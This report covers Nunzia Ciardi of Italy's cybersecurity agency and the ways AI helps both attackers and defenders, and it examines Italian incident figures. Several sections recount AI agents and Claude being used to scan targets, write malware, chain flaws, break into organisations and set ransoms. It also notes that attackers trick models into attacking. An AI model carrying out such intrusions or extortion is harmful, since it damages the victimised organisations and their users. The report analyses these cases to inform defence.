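# Nunzia Ciardi on artificial intelligence as a weapon and a shield in cybersecurity

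## Who is Nunzia Ciardi, and what does her agency do about AI?

Nunzia Ciardi is deputy director general of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, or ACN), which works to make the country's computer systems harder to attack and quicker to repair. Since at least 2024 she has argued publicly that artificial intelligence helps both attackers, who can use it to find weak points in a network and develop malicious software, and defenders, who can use it to spot intruders and decide how to respond. She also wants Italy to become more resilient, meaning better able to keep essential services running during an attack and to restore them quickly afterwards.

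She came to the agency from the police. According to Womentech's *Nunzia Ciardi*, a speaker's biography, she was the first woman to lead the Postal and Communications Police, which investigates cybercrime. Its roughly two thousand specialists deal with hacking, online financial fraud, cyberterrorism and child abuse material, and they help protect the networks behind critical infrastructure. In 2018 she published a book on using smartphones sensibly. She has been at ACN since 16 September 2021, six weeks after Parliament confirmed the decree that created it, and she stayed on as deputy when the agency changed directors in June 2026. Her background in investigation and public education probably makes her a better guide to what criminals do with a new tool than to how the tool will develop.

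### What ACN does, and what it leaves to the police

Before 2021, several Italian institutions shared responsibility for cybersecurity, with none in charge overall. Mastrantonio (2026), in *Sicurezza digitale e governance nazionale*, describes how decree-law 82 of June 2021 changed this. The Prime Minister sets the political direction, and ACN draws up the national strategy, coordinates the other public bodies, certifies the security of products and builds the country's capacity to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. The police still prevent and prosecute computer crime, the defence ministry still handles military cyber defence, and the intelligence services still gather intelligence.

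If criminals lock a hospital's records, ACN's specialists help the hospital work out how far the intruders got and restore its systems, and they warn other hospitals that run the same software. The Postal Police look for the culprits. ACN does not assign blame, even when a foreign government is a suspect. Andrea Quacivi, the director since June, said this was not the agency's responsibility when he was asked about foreign actors behind recent attacks, according to il Giornale's *Guerra ibrida, l'allarme del capo dell'Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale* (2026). The names can be confusing because the police now have their own central directorate for forensic science and "cyber security". The *Quaderno Polizia Cibernetica* (2025) presents the directorate's creation as a response to an increasingly organised threat.

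Vittorio Colao, the innovation minister when the government set ACN up, wanted an authority with strong technical and operational skills that could help both public bodies and private firms. Pace (2026), in *Serve un'accelerazione, più ingegneri e meno giuristi per la sfida hacker*, reports that when Colao was asked in November 2026 whether ACN still honours that mission, he replied somewhat indirectly that the field needs more engineers and computer scientists and fewer lawyers and economists. The agency has at least been hiring technical people. Its recruitment notice, *90 assunzioni di esperti con orientamento tecnico scientifico* (ACN, 2025), offered 90 permanent posts, including 12 for specialists in AI systems, 10 for inspectors and 3 for cryptographers.

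### CSIRT Italia and the rules on reporting

CSIRT Italia, ACN's Computer Security Incident Response Team, deals with cyberattacks from day to day. It receives reports of attacks, sends out alerts and helps victims.

Much of its work concerns malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer. One example is an email attachment that looks like an invoice but records every password the reader types. Ransomware is malware that locks or encrypts data so that the attacker can demand payment. A dentist might arrive on Monday to find every patient file unreadable and a ransom demand on the screen. In a DDoS attack, the attacker floods an online service with traffic until it stops working, which doesn't require breaking in. Prank callers could keep a pizzeria's real customers from getting through in the same way.

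CSIRT Italia counts cyber events and incidents separately. A cyber event is any occurrence that the team handles, whether or not it did damage. An incident is an event whose impact on the victim has been confirmed. If someone tries a stolen password on a town council's email and fails, that can be an event. It is an incident if the password works and the intruder reads the mayor's correspondence. ACN's *Relazione sull'attività svolta dall'Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale* (2026), its report to Parliament on 2025, recorded a 38% rise in malicious events but only a 7% rise in incidents.

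The team also acts as a go-between for people who find security flaws. Under a national policy that ACN was completing at the end of 2025, a researcher who finds a flaw in a clinic's booking software, for example, can report it to CSIRT Italia. The team then contacts the maker so that the flaw can be fixed before it becomes public. The policy does not protect researchers from civil or criminal liability, and ACN warns them to stay within the criminal law.

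ACN's authority over private companies comes mostly from NIS 2, the EU directive that requires important organisations to secure their systems and report serious incidents. A water company under NIS 2, for example, has to protect the computers that run its pumps and report it if an intruder reaches them. Italy adopted the directive through a decree of 2024 and made ACN the supervising authority. More than 30,000 organisations registered in the first round. After checking them, ACN put over 21,800 on its list for 2025, including more than 4,000 manufacturers, more than 3,000 food businesses and more than 2,000 health care organisations. Size is one of the main tests for inclusion. About 1,600 organisations asked for relief under a clause meant to prevent disproportionate results, and ACN granted it in 31% of cases.

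Once ACN notifies an organisation that it is on the list, the organisation has nine months before it must report significant incidents and eighteen months to put basic security measures in place. Under ACN's timetable, organisations will complete those measures by December 2026, and supervision will increase gradually from January 2027. So far the agency has done much to explain the rules, and its NIS 2 help desk has handled more than 45,000 exchanges.

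When thousands of organisations acquire a duty to report attacks, reports go up even if attackers do nothing new, and this affects everything ACN publishes about attacks. In its report to Parliament, the agency attributed part of the apparent growth in the threat to notifications under NIS 2 and a 2024 Italian law. The same caution applies to figures for the first half of 2026. Zazoom's *Ciardi Acn* (2026), a news aggregator's notice of an interview with Ciardi, gives a 47% rise in events for that period, under a headline about notifications rising by 310%.

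### What the AI law added

Law 132 of September 2025, Italy's first general law on artificial intelligence, also made ACN a regulator of AI. According to ACN's chapter on legislation, the agency is now the market surveillance authority for AI and the national point of contact. It can supervise AI systems and impose penalties where those systems endanger public safety, the resilience of digital infrastructure or the strategic interests of the state. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) is the notifying authority, which assesses, accredits and monitors the organisations that check whether AI systems comply with the rules. The two agencies must also jointly run regulatory "sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies can try out AI systems under the authorities' supervision.

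The law also requires ACN to promote AI as a resource for national cybersecurity, including through agreements with private companies. It gives the agency a place on the governing bodies of venture capital funds that may invest up to a billion euros in firms working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications. There is some tension between policing AI products, promoting AI and helping to direct money to AI companies. ACN says policing and promotion belong together because AI systems are themselves open to attack, since an intruder can tamper with how a model works and make it unreliable.

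ACN can use its market surveillance powers on companies that openly sell or deploy AI systems, but these powers give it very little control over a gang abroad that uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails or runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Against such attackers, the agency has to rely on its older tools: alerts, help for victims and the security duties under NIS 2.

### Her view of AI, and where she has stated it

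Ciardi gave her fullest account in an interview with the magazine Cybersecurity Trends (2024). She said security systems had already used AI for years to search huge amounts of data in real time for suspicious activity and to analyse how malware behaves. Generative AI could go further by giving a human analyst a clear picture of an attack and suggesting what to do, which would relieve specialists of repetitive work and partly make up for the shortage of them. Attackers, she said, use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, to build malware that adapts to defences, and to identify the most vulnerable supply chains. She argued that AI can be used to counter AI, with advances on each side met by advances on the other. She wanted people to keep control of ethics and aims, an arrangement she called "augmented intelligence". She also warned against overestimating AI's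 contribution to security, citing "automation bias", the habit of trusting an automatic system too much. An analyst who sees no warning on the screen may stop looking for the weakness that the software cannot detect.

"Weapon and shield" is shorthand for this position; the closest she comes to the phrase in that interview is the line about setting AI against AI. She also does not say explicitly there that AI lowers the barrier to entry, meaning the skill, time and money a person needs to mount an attack. For example, a swindler who speaks no Italian once needed an accomplice to write a believable message from an Italian bank, but can now use a chatbot. Quacivi made the point explicitly in November 2026, when, as il Giornale reported, he said that attacks had become "rapid, scalable and accessible", whereas they used to take much longer and demand strong skills. Ciardi's 2024 account describes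 a person at the keyboard taking advice from the software. It does not discuss AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. An agent asked to arrange a weekend away, for instance, compares the trains, books the hotel and puts both in the calendar. This ability to work alone is useful to both intruders and defenders.

That interview, in the magazine's first issue of 2024, contains her earliest traceable remarks on AI. The rest of the record consists of further interviews, short conference comments and news agency reports, nearly all in Italian. There is no known long paper on AI under her own name. When the journal Mondo Digitale featured ACN's work in March 2024, Luca Nicoletti, Monica Scannapieco, Mara Sorella and Marco Centenaro wrote the article on AI and cybersecurity, according to the journal's *Editoriale* (2024).

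Her emphasis has shifted since then, though perhaps less than the headlines suggest. At an event on AI held in Rome by Adnkronos, an Italian news agency, she hardly mentioned attacks. She talked about Italy's competitiveness and training, and insisted that the field needs people from the humanities as well as engineers. The recording has no exact date, but her reference to AI's place at the G7 suggests 2024 or soon after. Her tone was graver at a conference on geopolitics on 9 July 2026, where she called the cyber threat "existential" and AI the crucial challenge of the day, capable of extraordinary results "for good and ill", according to the agency report in OlbiaNotizie's *Cybersicurezza, Ciardi (Acn): "Fattore abilitante per esistenza stessa società digitali"*. She also accurately described ACN as one of the national reference agencies for AI, a role it shares with AgID and which the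 2025 law had made official. By November the headlines were about money and elections. Zazoom's *Ciardi* (2026) summarises an interview with la Repubblica in which she called for more investment and warned that votes were at risk of manipulation.

Ciardi has described AI as both a weapon and a shield from the start. She now talks more about the national stakes, though some of that must come from the setting, since she has gone from explaining the technology in a trade magazine to discussing its meaning for Italy at a geopolitics conference. A more concrete change concerns encryption. In 2024 Ciardi named quantum computers as the danger to the codes that protect online payments and messages. On 5 December 2026, ACN called for a faster review of encrypted systems because of AI, according to Zazoom's *AI Agenzia per la cybersicurezza lancia l'allarme* (2026), but the notice does not attribute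 that appeal to her.

Ciardi's own views should be kept distinct from her agency's, because a deputy director speaking in public usually gives the institution's line. ACN made her argument in its most general form when it told Parliament that every technological innovation contains both threats and opportunities, and Quacivi's remarks on attackers fit it too. Because all three statements come from one agency, they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Ciardi may well know things that outsiders do not, since CSIRT Italia sees cases that never reach the newspapers, but a short interview rarely gives the reader a case or a number to check. Her organisation also needs staff and money, which gives it a reason to describe threats as grave, though they may in fact be grave. If she leaves AI agents out of a five-minute comment, we can't infer what she thinks of them. Her remarks probably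 reveal most about her own judgement when they don't help her employer. The best example is her 2024 warning against expecting too much from AI in defence, a use of the technology that her agency now has a legal duty to promote.

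## How does AI make attacks easier, and does the evidence bear her out?

Ciardi made her most specific remarks on how attackers use AI in a 2024 interview with Cybersecurity Trends. The uses she listed, such as building malware that adapts to defences, are things that competent attackers, rather than beginners, already do and might do faster with AI. An ACN speaker made a similar point at the Women Economic Forum while the EU was still working on its AI Act, saying that attackers used AI to make their activities more efficient. Decode39 published that speech without naming the speaker, so it is safest to treat it as the agency's view.

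Ciardi has spoken more bluntly about cybercriminals than about the tools they use. In June 2025, without mentioning AI, she called cybercrime "structured and transnational, hard to counter and highly profitable", according to Prima Pagina News' *Cybersicurezza, Acn* (2025). ACN's figures for 2024, presented at the same event, showed 165 attacks a month and 2,734 victims, twice as many as in 2023, with ransomware the leading threat. L'Opinionista's *Crescono gli attacchi informatici ma mancano i "difensori"* (2026) quotes her as saying in July 2026 that attacks often hit public bodies, hospitals, companies and critical infrastructure.

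### Why lower costs matter in an organised market

Lower costs influence organised criminals who work for profit more than they would scattered hobbyists. A profit-seeking gang will attempt an attack if the ransom, multiplied by the chance that the victim pays, exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that one small firm in fifty would pay €20,000 after a carefully prepared attack, so that each attempt brings in €400 on average. If the preparation takes €600 of a skilled person's time, the gang leaves small firms alone and goes after bigger ones. If AI cuts the cost to €100, small firms become worth attacking even though their defences haven't changed.

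Shortcuts also spread through criminal suppliers, who sell them to every customer, whereas a lone hacker may keep one private. According to Digital Watch's *Interpol warns AI is increasing scale and accessibility of cybercrime*, criminal networks increasingly outsource their technical work, and some buy phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) as a service. Slides from CSI Piemonte, a public IT consortium in Piedmont, quote a trade magazine on a possible next step, in which sellers move from offering tools to offering an AI agent that scouts targets, breaks in, steals data and extorts victims.

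If cybercrime is as profitable as Ciardi says, a lack of money was probably never the main limit on it. Gangs would already like to carry out more attacks, and a shortage of skilled people is one likely reason they don't. AI eases that shortage, but it helps less with other obstacles, such as victims who refuse to pay or police who trace the money.

### From choosing a target to demanding a ransom

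The savings differ from one stage of an attack to the next. Imagine a furniture maker with forty employees and one part-time IT technician.

The attackers first have to find the company. Altvater (2025), an analyst at the body that runs Portugal's academic network, writes that automated scanning can find vulnerable systems across large networks in minutes, which leaves defenders much less time to install security updates. Scanning is older than generative AI. AI mainly saves attackers the work of reading through the results and deciding which ones are worth pursuing.

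Next, the attackers deceive somebody. The bookkeeper receives a message in good Italian that mentions the trade fair where the owner spoke last week. A fluent swindler could always have written that message, but was unlikely to write one for each of ten thousand bookkeepers. AI reduces both the labour and the language skill required. *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, describes phishing campaigns that tailor each message to the victim's online history, and fake voices and videos that criminals can base on a handful of photos from social media.

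AI has reduced the technical skill needed to break into a company's systems. Altvater describes AI helping to write malware that keeps changing its own code, so that antivirus software has trouble recognising it. Current models can also find exploitable flaws in the company's software within hours, which saves attackers time.

Intruders who break into a bookkeeper's laptop usually need to spread from there to the server that holds the company's orders and designs, which has traditionally required a patient expert. AI agents can now do some of that work by looking for badly configured systems and combining small flaws into a route through the network. This may well be where AI saves attackers the most work, because it replaces the people who are hardest to recruit.

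Finally, the gang decides how much to demand. It wants the most the furniture maker can pay, and finding that figure means going through the company's finances. This is tedious for a person, but a language model can do it quickly.

### More people can attack

"AI makes attacks easier" can mean that more people can attack, that skilled attackers can attack more often, or that attacks become more capable. One can be true without the others. For example, AI could help skilled attackers launch more attacks without enabling novices to carry them out.

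Officials have said for years that AI brings in new attackers. In January 2024 Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said that less capable people were using AI to guide hacking operations they could not otherwise have managed, according to Reuters' *AI advances risk facilitating cyber crime, top US officials say* (2024). Neal Jetton, Interpol's cybercrime director, has made a similar point about online scams. Teiss' *AI is lowering the barrier to entry for cyber-attacks* bases its argument partly on a 2026 assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, which treats automation and AI as a defining feature of modern cybercrime. These accounts are informed, but readers can't use them to check who the new attackers are or what they could do before.

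The most detailed Italian evidence is ACN's guidance of November 2026 on AI agents. Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI* reports that the agency had detected several attacks on Italian targets in which criminals used such agents. The criminals mostly relied on four freely available programs made for penetration testing, in which a company has specialists attack its own systems to find weaknesses. In one of the programs, a human gives written instructions, and a coordinating agent plans the operation and divides the work among five others, whose jobs range from gathering information to maintaining the intruders' access. ACN concluded that less skilled criminals can now carry out such attacks. According to Tgcom24's *Cybersicurezza, Acn* (2026), the agency believes that even attackers without much organisation can be effective on a scale that traditional methods rarely allow.

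That conclusion concerns what the programs make possible. It doesn't establish that novices carried out the Italian attacks, since an experienced gang would also have good reasons to use the same free software. If many new extortionists had appeared, ransomware incidents should have risen, but Italy recorded 12% fewer in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, as Ciardi reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ciardi (Acn): "More reports on cyber risk"* (2026). Newcomers may prefer simple fraud, which those figures leave out. It has very probably become easier to start carrying out attacks, but nobody has shown convincingly how many people have done so as a result.

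### Skilled attackers can attack more often

There is stronger evidence that AI multiplies what one attacker can do. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published a report on criminals' misuse of its product. In the report's best-known case, a single operator used Claude to break into 17 organisations in a month, in fields from health care to defence, and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. According to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, an Italian online newspaper, Claude scanned thousands of potential entry points, wrote customised malware and estimated how much each victim could afford.

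The case supports the claim about volume much better than the claim that anyone can now be a hacker, which commentators often cite it to prove. One person broke into an organisation more often than every other day, which would normally have required a specialised team, but that person may not have been a beginner. The sums are also what the attacker demanded, which can be much more than victims pay.

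AI also helps more established attackers, according to Sherrod DeGrippo, who heads threat intelligence at Microsoft. She says that AI agents take over "janitorial-type work", the repetitive tasks behind a large attack, and leave the attackers free for strategy. AI-RADAR's *AI as a tool for cybercriminals*, which summarises her remarks, names North Korea as one of the first countries to exploit this. ACN's guidance suggests a similar benefit, because an agent that completes an attack in a few hours without human intervention leaves the attacker free to start another.

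The slides from CSI Piemonte repeat a newspaper's report that nearly 40% of some 900 serious incidents in Italy in the first half of 2025 directly involved generative AI, and that criminals used language models for more than 80% of phishing emails. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this reliably. A well-written email has no label showing whether AI wrote it, and "involved" could cover anything from a chatbot that corrected the grammar to an agent that ran the whole operation. The figures suggest that AI has become an ordinary tool for criminals, but they are little help in estimating how many attacks would have failed, or never happened, without it.

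### Attacks become more capable

The evidence here comes largely from espionage. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which, by its own account, the attackers were "using AI not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves". That goes further than what Ciardi described in 2024, which was software that advises a person. The research firm Forrester was more cautious, writing in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* that the operation "borders on being agentic". It still considered the operation much more sophisticated than the uses of AI that Google had described shortly before, such as malware that calls on a language model to help it avoid detection.

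By the following summer, the qualification seemed less necessary. In early July 2026, according to the Israeli security company Dream, attackers with suspected links to China used eight AI agents over four days to break into a Taiwanese government network, compromise accounts and steal data, with minimal human oversight. Dream's account appears in the Financial Times and Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026). In Italy, ACN saw agents combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, change their methods as they went and write malicious code on the spot to get past a computer's defences. Punto Informatico reports that attackers have also targeted the European Commission and several US agencies, including the CIA, with one of the four programs in ACN's guidance.

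Human teams were breaking into governments long before AI could help, so a breach in Taiwan doesn't by itself prove that AI can reach targets people could not. The operation was new in how little supervision it needed and how fast it went. Speed becomes a capability of its own once an attacker can find and exploit a flaw before the defender patches it. In *Cybersecurity, AI amplifies an attack but does not drive it*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore, Valentini warns against rushing to call AI agents "autonomous weapons", since people still trick the models into attacking, but she accepts that the agents can do more targeted and repeatable damage. That seems about right for the cases so far, in which people still picked the targets and set the aims, even where they left nearly everything else to software.

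In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the intelligence-sharing Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that increasingly powerful AI models posed a danger within months, not years. Punto Informatico's *Modelli AI sempre più potenti* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example. The agencies said AI could also improve defences, but they feared large-scale attacks that would devastate national economies. Part of the warning soon proved right. The Taiwan operation began about a week later, and by November ACN had found AI agents being used against Italian targets, though neither case came close to devastating an economy.

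Little of the agencies' advice is new. They want organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, install updates faster, deal with old software that its maker no longer supports, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. ACN's list overlaps heavily with theirs. It includes a second proof of identity at login, prompt updates, switching off unneeded services, watching for odd patterns of access, and keeping backups offline. Quacivi, ACN's director, said that in the face of such attacks "technological debt", meaning neglected and outdated systems, could prove fatal. If these remedies are the right ones, AI agents are mostly exploiting weaknesses that specialists have complained about for years, but sooner and in more places at once.

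### How far to trust the companies that report the cases

Many of the best-documented cases come from firms with something to sell. Dream is a security company, and Anthropic sells the model that the criminals used. Forrester complains of "security vendor hype" about AI-powered attacks, and one episode from 2025 supports this complaint. The security firm ESET said it had discovered PromptLock, ransomware that used a freely available OpenAI model to write its own instructions as it ran. Researchers at New York University then said it was their prototype, which they had uploaded to a file-checking service during testing. PromptLock was evidence that such ransomware could be made, but not that criminals had made any. Barracuda's *First signs of AI-enabled ransomware attacks emerge* (2025), a post on another security firm's blog, explains the prototype's origin but keeps the alarming headline.

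Commercial interest is a good reason to doubt percentages without a clear method and superlatives, such as the description of the Taiwan breach as the first fully autonomous operation. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks took place. Anthropic had to admit that criminals were using its product, which is embarrassing even if it also advertises the product's power. An AI company can see what its customers ask a model to do, while the police and the victims usually see only the damage. But the company can't see criminals who run a downloaded model on their own machines, so the published cases could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

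Public agencies don't sell security software, though they sometimes repeat what companies tell them. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, said that AI-driven attacks were becoming "more precise and devastating" as she launched a study based on data from police forces across the EU, AP (2025) reported, but that phrase can't be checked. ACN's November findings are harder to dismiss because the agency detected the attacks itself. Through CSIRT Italia, it is also well placed to say how common they are, but so far, according to Punto Informatico, it has reported several attacks and a rising trend without giving a figure for either.

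## How does AI help defenders, and are they keeping up?

In 2024 Ciardi said AI could help defenders spot attacks and decide how to respond. She has added little on the subject since. When she reviewed the first half of 2026 with Il Sole 24 Ore in July, she said Italy's defences had improved but didn't mention AI.

### Spotting unusual behaviour

Traditional antivirus software compares each file with a list of known malware, so it misses malware that is new or keeps rewriting its own code. AI systems can instead learn what normal network activity looks like and flag anything that departs from it.

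A payroll clerk at a hospital in Bologna might log in between eight and five and open about forty files a day. If an intruder uses her password to log in from abroad at three in the morning and starts copying thousands of patient records, a list of known malware would not detect the intrusion, because no malware is needed. A system with several weeks of data on her account's activity will rate the session as very unlikely, and can warn an analyst or lock the account within seconds. ACN's *Operational Summary II semestre 2025* (2026) lists previously stolen passwords among the most frequent entry points, alongside malicious emails and software flaws.

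Generative AI helps with the next step, which is working out what the intruder did and how to respond. A language model can read the records from the clerk's laptop, the email server and the patient database, which an analyst would otherwise have to piece together. It can then summarize what the intruder accessed and suggest locking two other accounts that logged in from the same address.

Unusual behaviour isn't always hostile, though. The clerk may be working from a hotel because the payroll is late. And a patient intruder can stay within the clerk's normal pattern by copying only thirty files a day.

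### Sorting the alarms

Attacks are so rare among the events on a network that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's network records a million actions a day and that ten of them belong to an intruder. The detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one harmless action in a thousand. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alarm, a day's alarms take 168 hours to check, which would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

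Now suppose an AI model reads the alarms first, correctly dismissing 95% of the false ones and mistakenly dismissing one of the nine real ones. That leaves the analysts with 50 false alarms and 8 real ones, which two people can get through in a day. The hospital has missed one real warning, but the other eight will probably lead an analyst to the same intruder. The trade-off gets worse if the staff assume that whatever the model dismissed was harmless, which is the "automation bias" that Ciardi warned about in 2024.

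Attackers can also change these numbers, since more attempts set off more alarms. Creatori di Futuro's *Come l'AI ha già stravolto l'intero settore della cybersecurity*, which draws on experts at the security firm Yarix, describes the risk that alerts overwhelm a team's analysis and let criminals through. It describes AI as mostly working alongside analysts for now, to save them time.

Massimo Marotti, who heads ACN's strategy and cooperation service, thinks both sides are gaining. In September 2026 he said that AI would increase the size of attacks but that the capacity for early defence had also grown, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Acn*. He recommended using AI "with caution and a critical spirit". The defences he then described were mostly non-AI measures: international cooperation, technical standards, regulation and the sharing of methods. His remark doesn't settle who is ahead,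 because he gave no measurements and compared a future growth in attacks with a past improvement in defence.

### The figures for the first half of 2026

In her July interview, Ciardi said CSIRT Italia had handled 2,171 cyber events in six months, 47% more than a year earlier. It received 1,160 notifications, a rise of 310%. Of these, 953 came from organisations under NIS 2, including 690 first-time notifications, and 207 were voluntary. Ransomware, DDoS attacks and compromised systems all fell. She attributed the rise in events to wider reporting and better detection, and the falls to faster and more widespread alerts, which let organisations fix weaknesses before attackers reach them.

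The machine-translated English version of the interview calls all 2,171 events "incidents", but only 1,072 of them had a confirmed impact, according to *ACN punta il dito contro AI* (2026), an account of the agency's half-year summary in the trade magazine Digitalic. The table compares the new figures with those in ACN's *Operational Summary 1° semestre 2025* (2025) and with the baselines that the 2026 comparisons state or imply.

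| | First half of 2025, as published then | First half of 2025, as used in 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber events | 1,549 | about 1,476 | 2,171 |
| Incidents | 346 | about 310 | 1,072 |
| Ransomware | 91 | 206 | 181 |
| DDoS attacks | 598 | 598 | 407 |
| Potentially compromised systems | 4,408 | 4,408 | 1,560 |

The discrepancy in event counts looks harmless, because ACN warns that it may update its figures and it probably removed some events on review. ACN first published a count of 1,549 for the first half of 2025, which would make the rise 40%. But Televideo Rai's *Cybersicurezza, più attacchi in Italia* gives ACN's total for 2025 as 2,729. Subtracting the 1,253 events of the second half leaves 1,476 for the first, which makes the rise 47%. The discrepancy in ransomware is harder to explain.

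### More attacks or more reports?

Ransomware and DDoS events fell, so other events account for the growth. These more than doubled, from 745 in the first half of 2025 (1,549 − 206 − 598) to 1,583 in the first half of 2026 (2,171 − 181 − 407).

The subtraction is rough because ACN can file one event under several types of threat, so an attack that combined ransomware with a DDoS flood would be subtracted twice. In the extreme case where every ransomware event was also a DDoS event, the remainders would be 951 and 1,764. Comparing the highest figure for 2025 with the lowest for 2026 still gives a rise of 66%, provided that each DDoS attack counts as one event.

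The remainder, which includes phishing, hijacked email accounts, stolen data on sale and defaced websites, grew by about 840 events. If Ciardi was comparing the same half of each year, notifications grew by nearly 880, from about 283 to 1,160. The two increases needn't match, because some notifications must concern ransomware and several can describe the same event. Still, the increase in reporting is large enough to account for most or all of the growth in events.

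The share of events with a confirmed impact also rose, from 22% in the first half of 2025 to 49% a year later. A duty to report serious incidents should have this effect, because it brings in cases where the damage has already happened. The changes by sector also fit this explanation. According to Digitalic, victims rose 176% in manufacturing, where many companies now have to report, but fell by nearly half in local and central government, which was already reporting. A general surge in attacks should have increased victims in both, although the fall in DDoS attacks, which often target public bodies, explains some of the difference.

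Ciardi's explanation of the rise is therefore probably mostly right, but the threat may also have grown. According to LaPresse, events had already risen 40% and incidents 90% in 2024, well before the NIS 2 reporting duty took full effect in January 2026. ACN attributed part of the growth in early 2025 to better detection and new rules, and the rest mainly to DDoS campaigns, exposed data and phishing. ACN's *Operational Summary luglio 2026* (2026) reports that the damage from incidents has stayed in line with recent months. That is mildly reassuring, but it is of little use for comparing 2026 with 2025.

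Clusit, an Italian information security organisation, keeps a separate count. It recorded 245 serious incidents in Italy in the first half of 2026, down from 280, while the worldwide total rose 71% to 4,911, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İtalya merkezli Clusit* (2026). These figures support Ciardi on the number of attacks, but high-severity incidents in Italy rose by about 20%, which is less reassuring.

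Stefania Craxi, who chairs the Senate's foreign affairs and defence committee, presented the 47% as a rise in attacks in the newspaper Libero, according to Decode39's *Italy cannot underestimate the cyber threat, senior senator warns*. Ciardi had warned against this reading. An event can be a failed attempt or a batch of stolen data that CSIRT Italia finds for sale, and the count can rise simply because more attacks are reported. Craxi's wider case for stronger defences and for citizens who can recognise manipulation doesn't depend on the figure.

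### How much have defences improved?

Ciardi's explanation of the falls is weaker. Her figure of 206 ransomware incidents for the first half of 2025 is more than twice the 91 attacks that ACN published at the time. It also exceeds two counts for the whole year. ACN's half-year summaries add up to 145, and TIM's *Cybersecurity report 2026* (2026), which the telecoms company produced with the Cyber Security Foundation, counts 166. ACN may have reclassified old cases or adopted a broader definition. Ransomware fell by 12% if the 181 cases of 2026 are comparable with the 206, but it doubled if they are comparable with the 91, perhaps only because more victims now come forward. Until ACN explains the difference, the fall is not reliable evidence that Italy's defences deserve praise or that AI hasn't brought in new extortionists.

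The DDoS figures match ACN's earlier count, but activist groups decide when to launch these campaigns, and CSIRT Italia counts an attack even if the website stays up. The effects of the attacks are therefore a better test of defence than their number. ACN found measurable disruption in 13% of DDoS attacks in the first half of 2025 and 7% in the second. Ciardi said that in February 2026, during the Winter Olympics, only 6% of attacks took a site offline, and for no more than fifteen minutes. Measurable disruption isn't quite the same as a site going offline, but the figures are good evidence that Italian organisations now cope better.

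The 65% drop in compromised systems is probably the least informative result, even though it looks the most impressive. ACN calls these systems "potentially compromised", and the number it finds depends on how hard it looks. In March 2025 it searched for hijacked surveillance cameras and similar devices and found 1,245. In May it searched for devices that criminals were using to spread ransomware and found 1,977. Together these searches would make up nearly three-quarters of the 4,408 counted in the first half of 2025, and ACN's *Operational Summary maggio 2025* (2025) lists 2,171 for May alone. The total rose to 5,904 in the second half of the year. In July 2026, just after the half-year that Ciardi praised, ACN counted 1,095. That month it also ran a special search for hacked websites and found 1,074.

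ACN seems to be sending more warnings. Zazoom's *Cybersicurezza inviati oltre 43mila alert preventivi nei primi sei mesi del 2026* (2026) reports over 43,000 preventive alerts, compared with 23,144 direct warnings in ACN's summary for the same months of 2025. Other comparisons are less reliable. Ciardi described 606 public alerts and bulletins as a 275% increase on the whole of 2025, but ACN's summaries list 736 public alerts for that year. She may have meant a narrower category.

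None of this tests her claim about AI, because ACN's headline indicators cover threats, victims and how attackers got in, but not whether either side used AI. A phishing email counts once whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and CSIRT Italia may never hear about an intrusion that an AI system stops at the first login. The totals could be the same whether AI was greatly helping attackers or defenders. ACN could learn more by asking victims about signs of AI agents and publishing the count every six months, starting with the Italian cases it had already detected by November 2026.

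### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

ACN reports that researchers and companies published 37,032 new software flaws in the international CVE catalogue in the first half of 2026, 54% more than a year earlier. According to Digitalic, the agency links the increase to the use of the most advanced AI models to examine code. The magazine adds that the pace of repairs has not increased.

To find a flaw, an AI model reads a program's code and looks for places where the program fails to check input, such as a form that accepts a longer name than it has room for. The model writes a test that exploits the suspected flaw and runs it to see whether the program fails. It can then draft a repair and rerun the tests. Attackers can use the same method, but a defender who finds the flaw first can fix it for every user at once.

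A repair protects users only once they install it. On 15 June 2026 CSIRT Italia warned that attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in an editing add-on for Joomla, a program for running websites. In July attackers used that flaw to deface more than 60 Italian sites, many belonging to local authorities, according to ACN. The attackers altered some pages but did no lasting damage. The warning had been public for at least two weeks, so finding the flaw sooner would not have helped these victims much.

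Preventing flaws would be even better than repairing them. One way to do this is formal verification, in which specialists write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain security property and a computer checks every step. Such a proof can establish, for instance, that a program will never crash with a memory error, whatever input it receives, while testing can only try some of those inputs. Writing these proofs has traditionally been very slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. If AI models can do much of that work, far more programs could have such proofs.

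Nobody would have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a computer can check the proof regardless of who wrote it. This may be the most promising defensive use of AI, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, however fast they work. But each proof covers only the properties someone chose to state, and it doesn't stop a criminal from using a stolen password.

Meanwhile, organisations have to install security patches faster, which can cause new problems. A patch changes how a program behaves, and another program may depend on the old behaviour. In July 2024 a faulty update to security software from the American company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The update was meant to help detect new attacks rather than fix a flaw, but hurried patches carry a similar risk.

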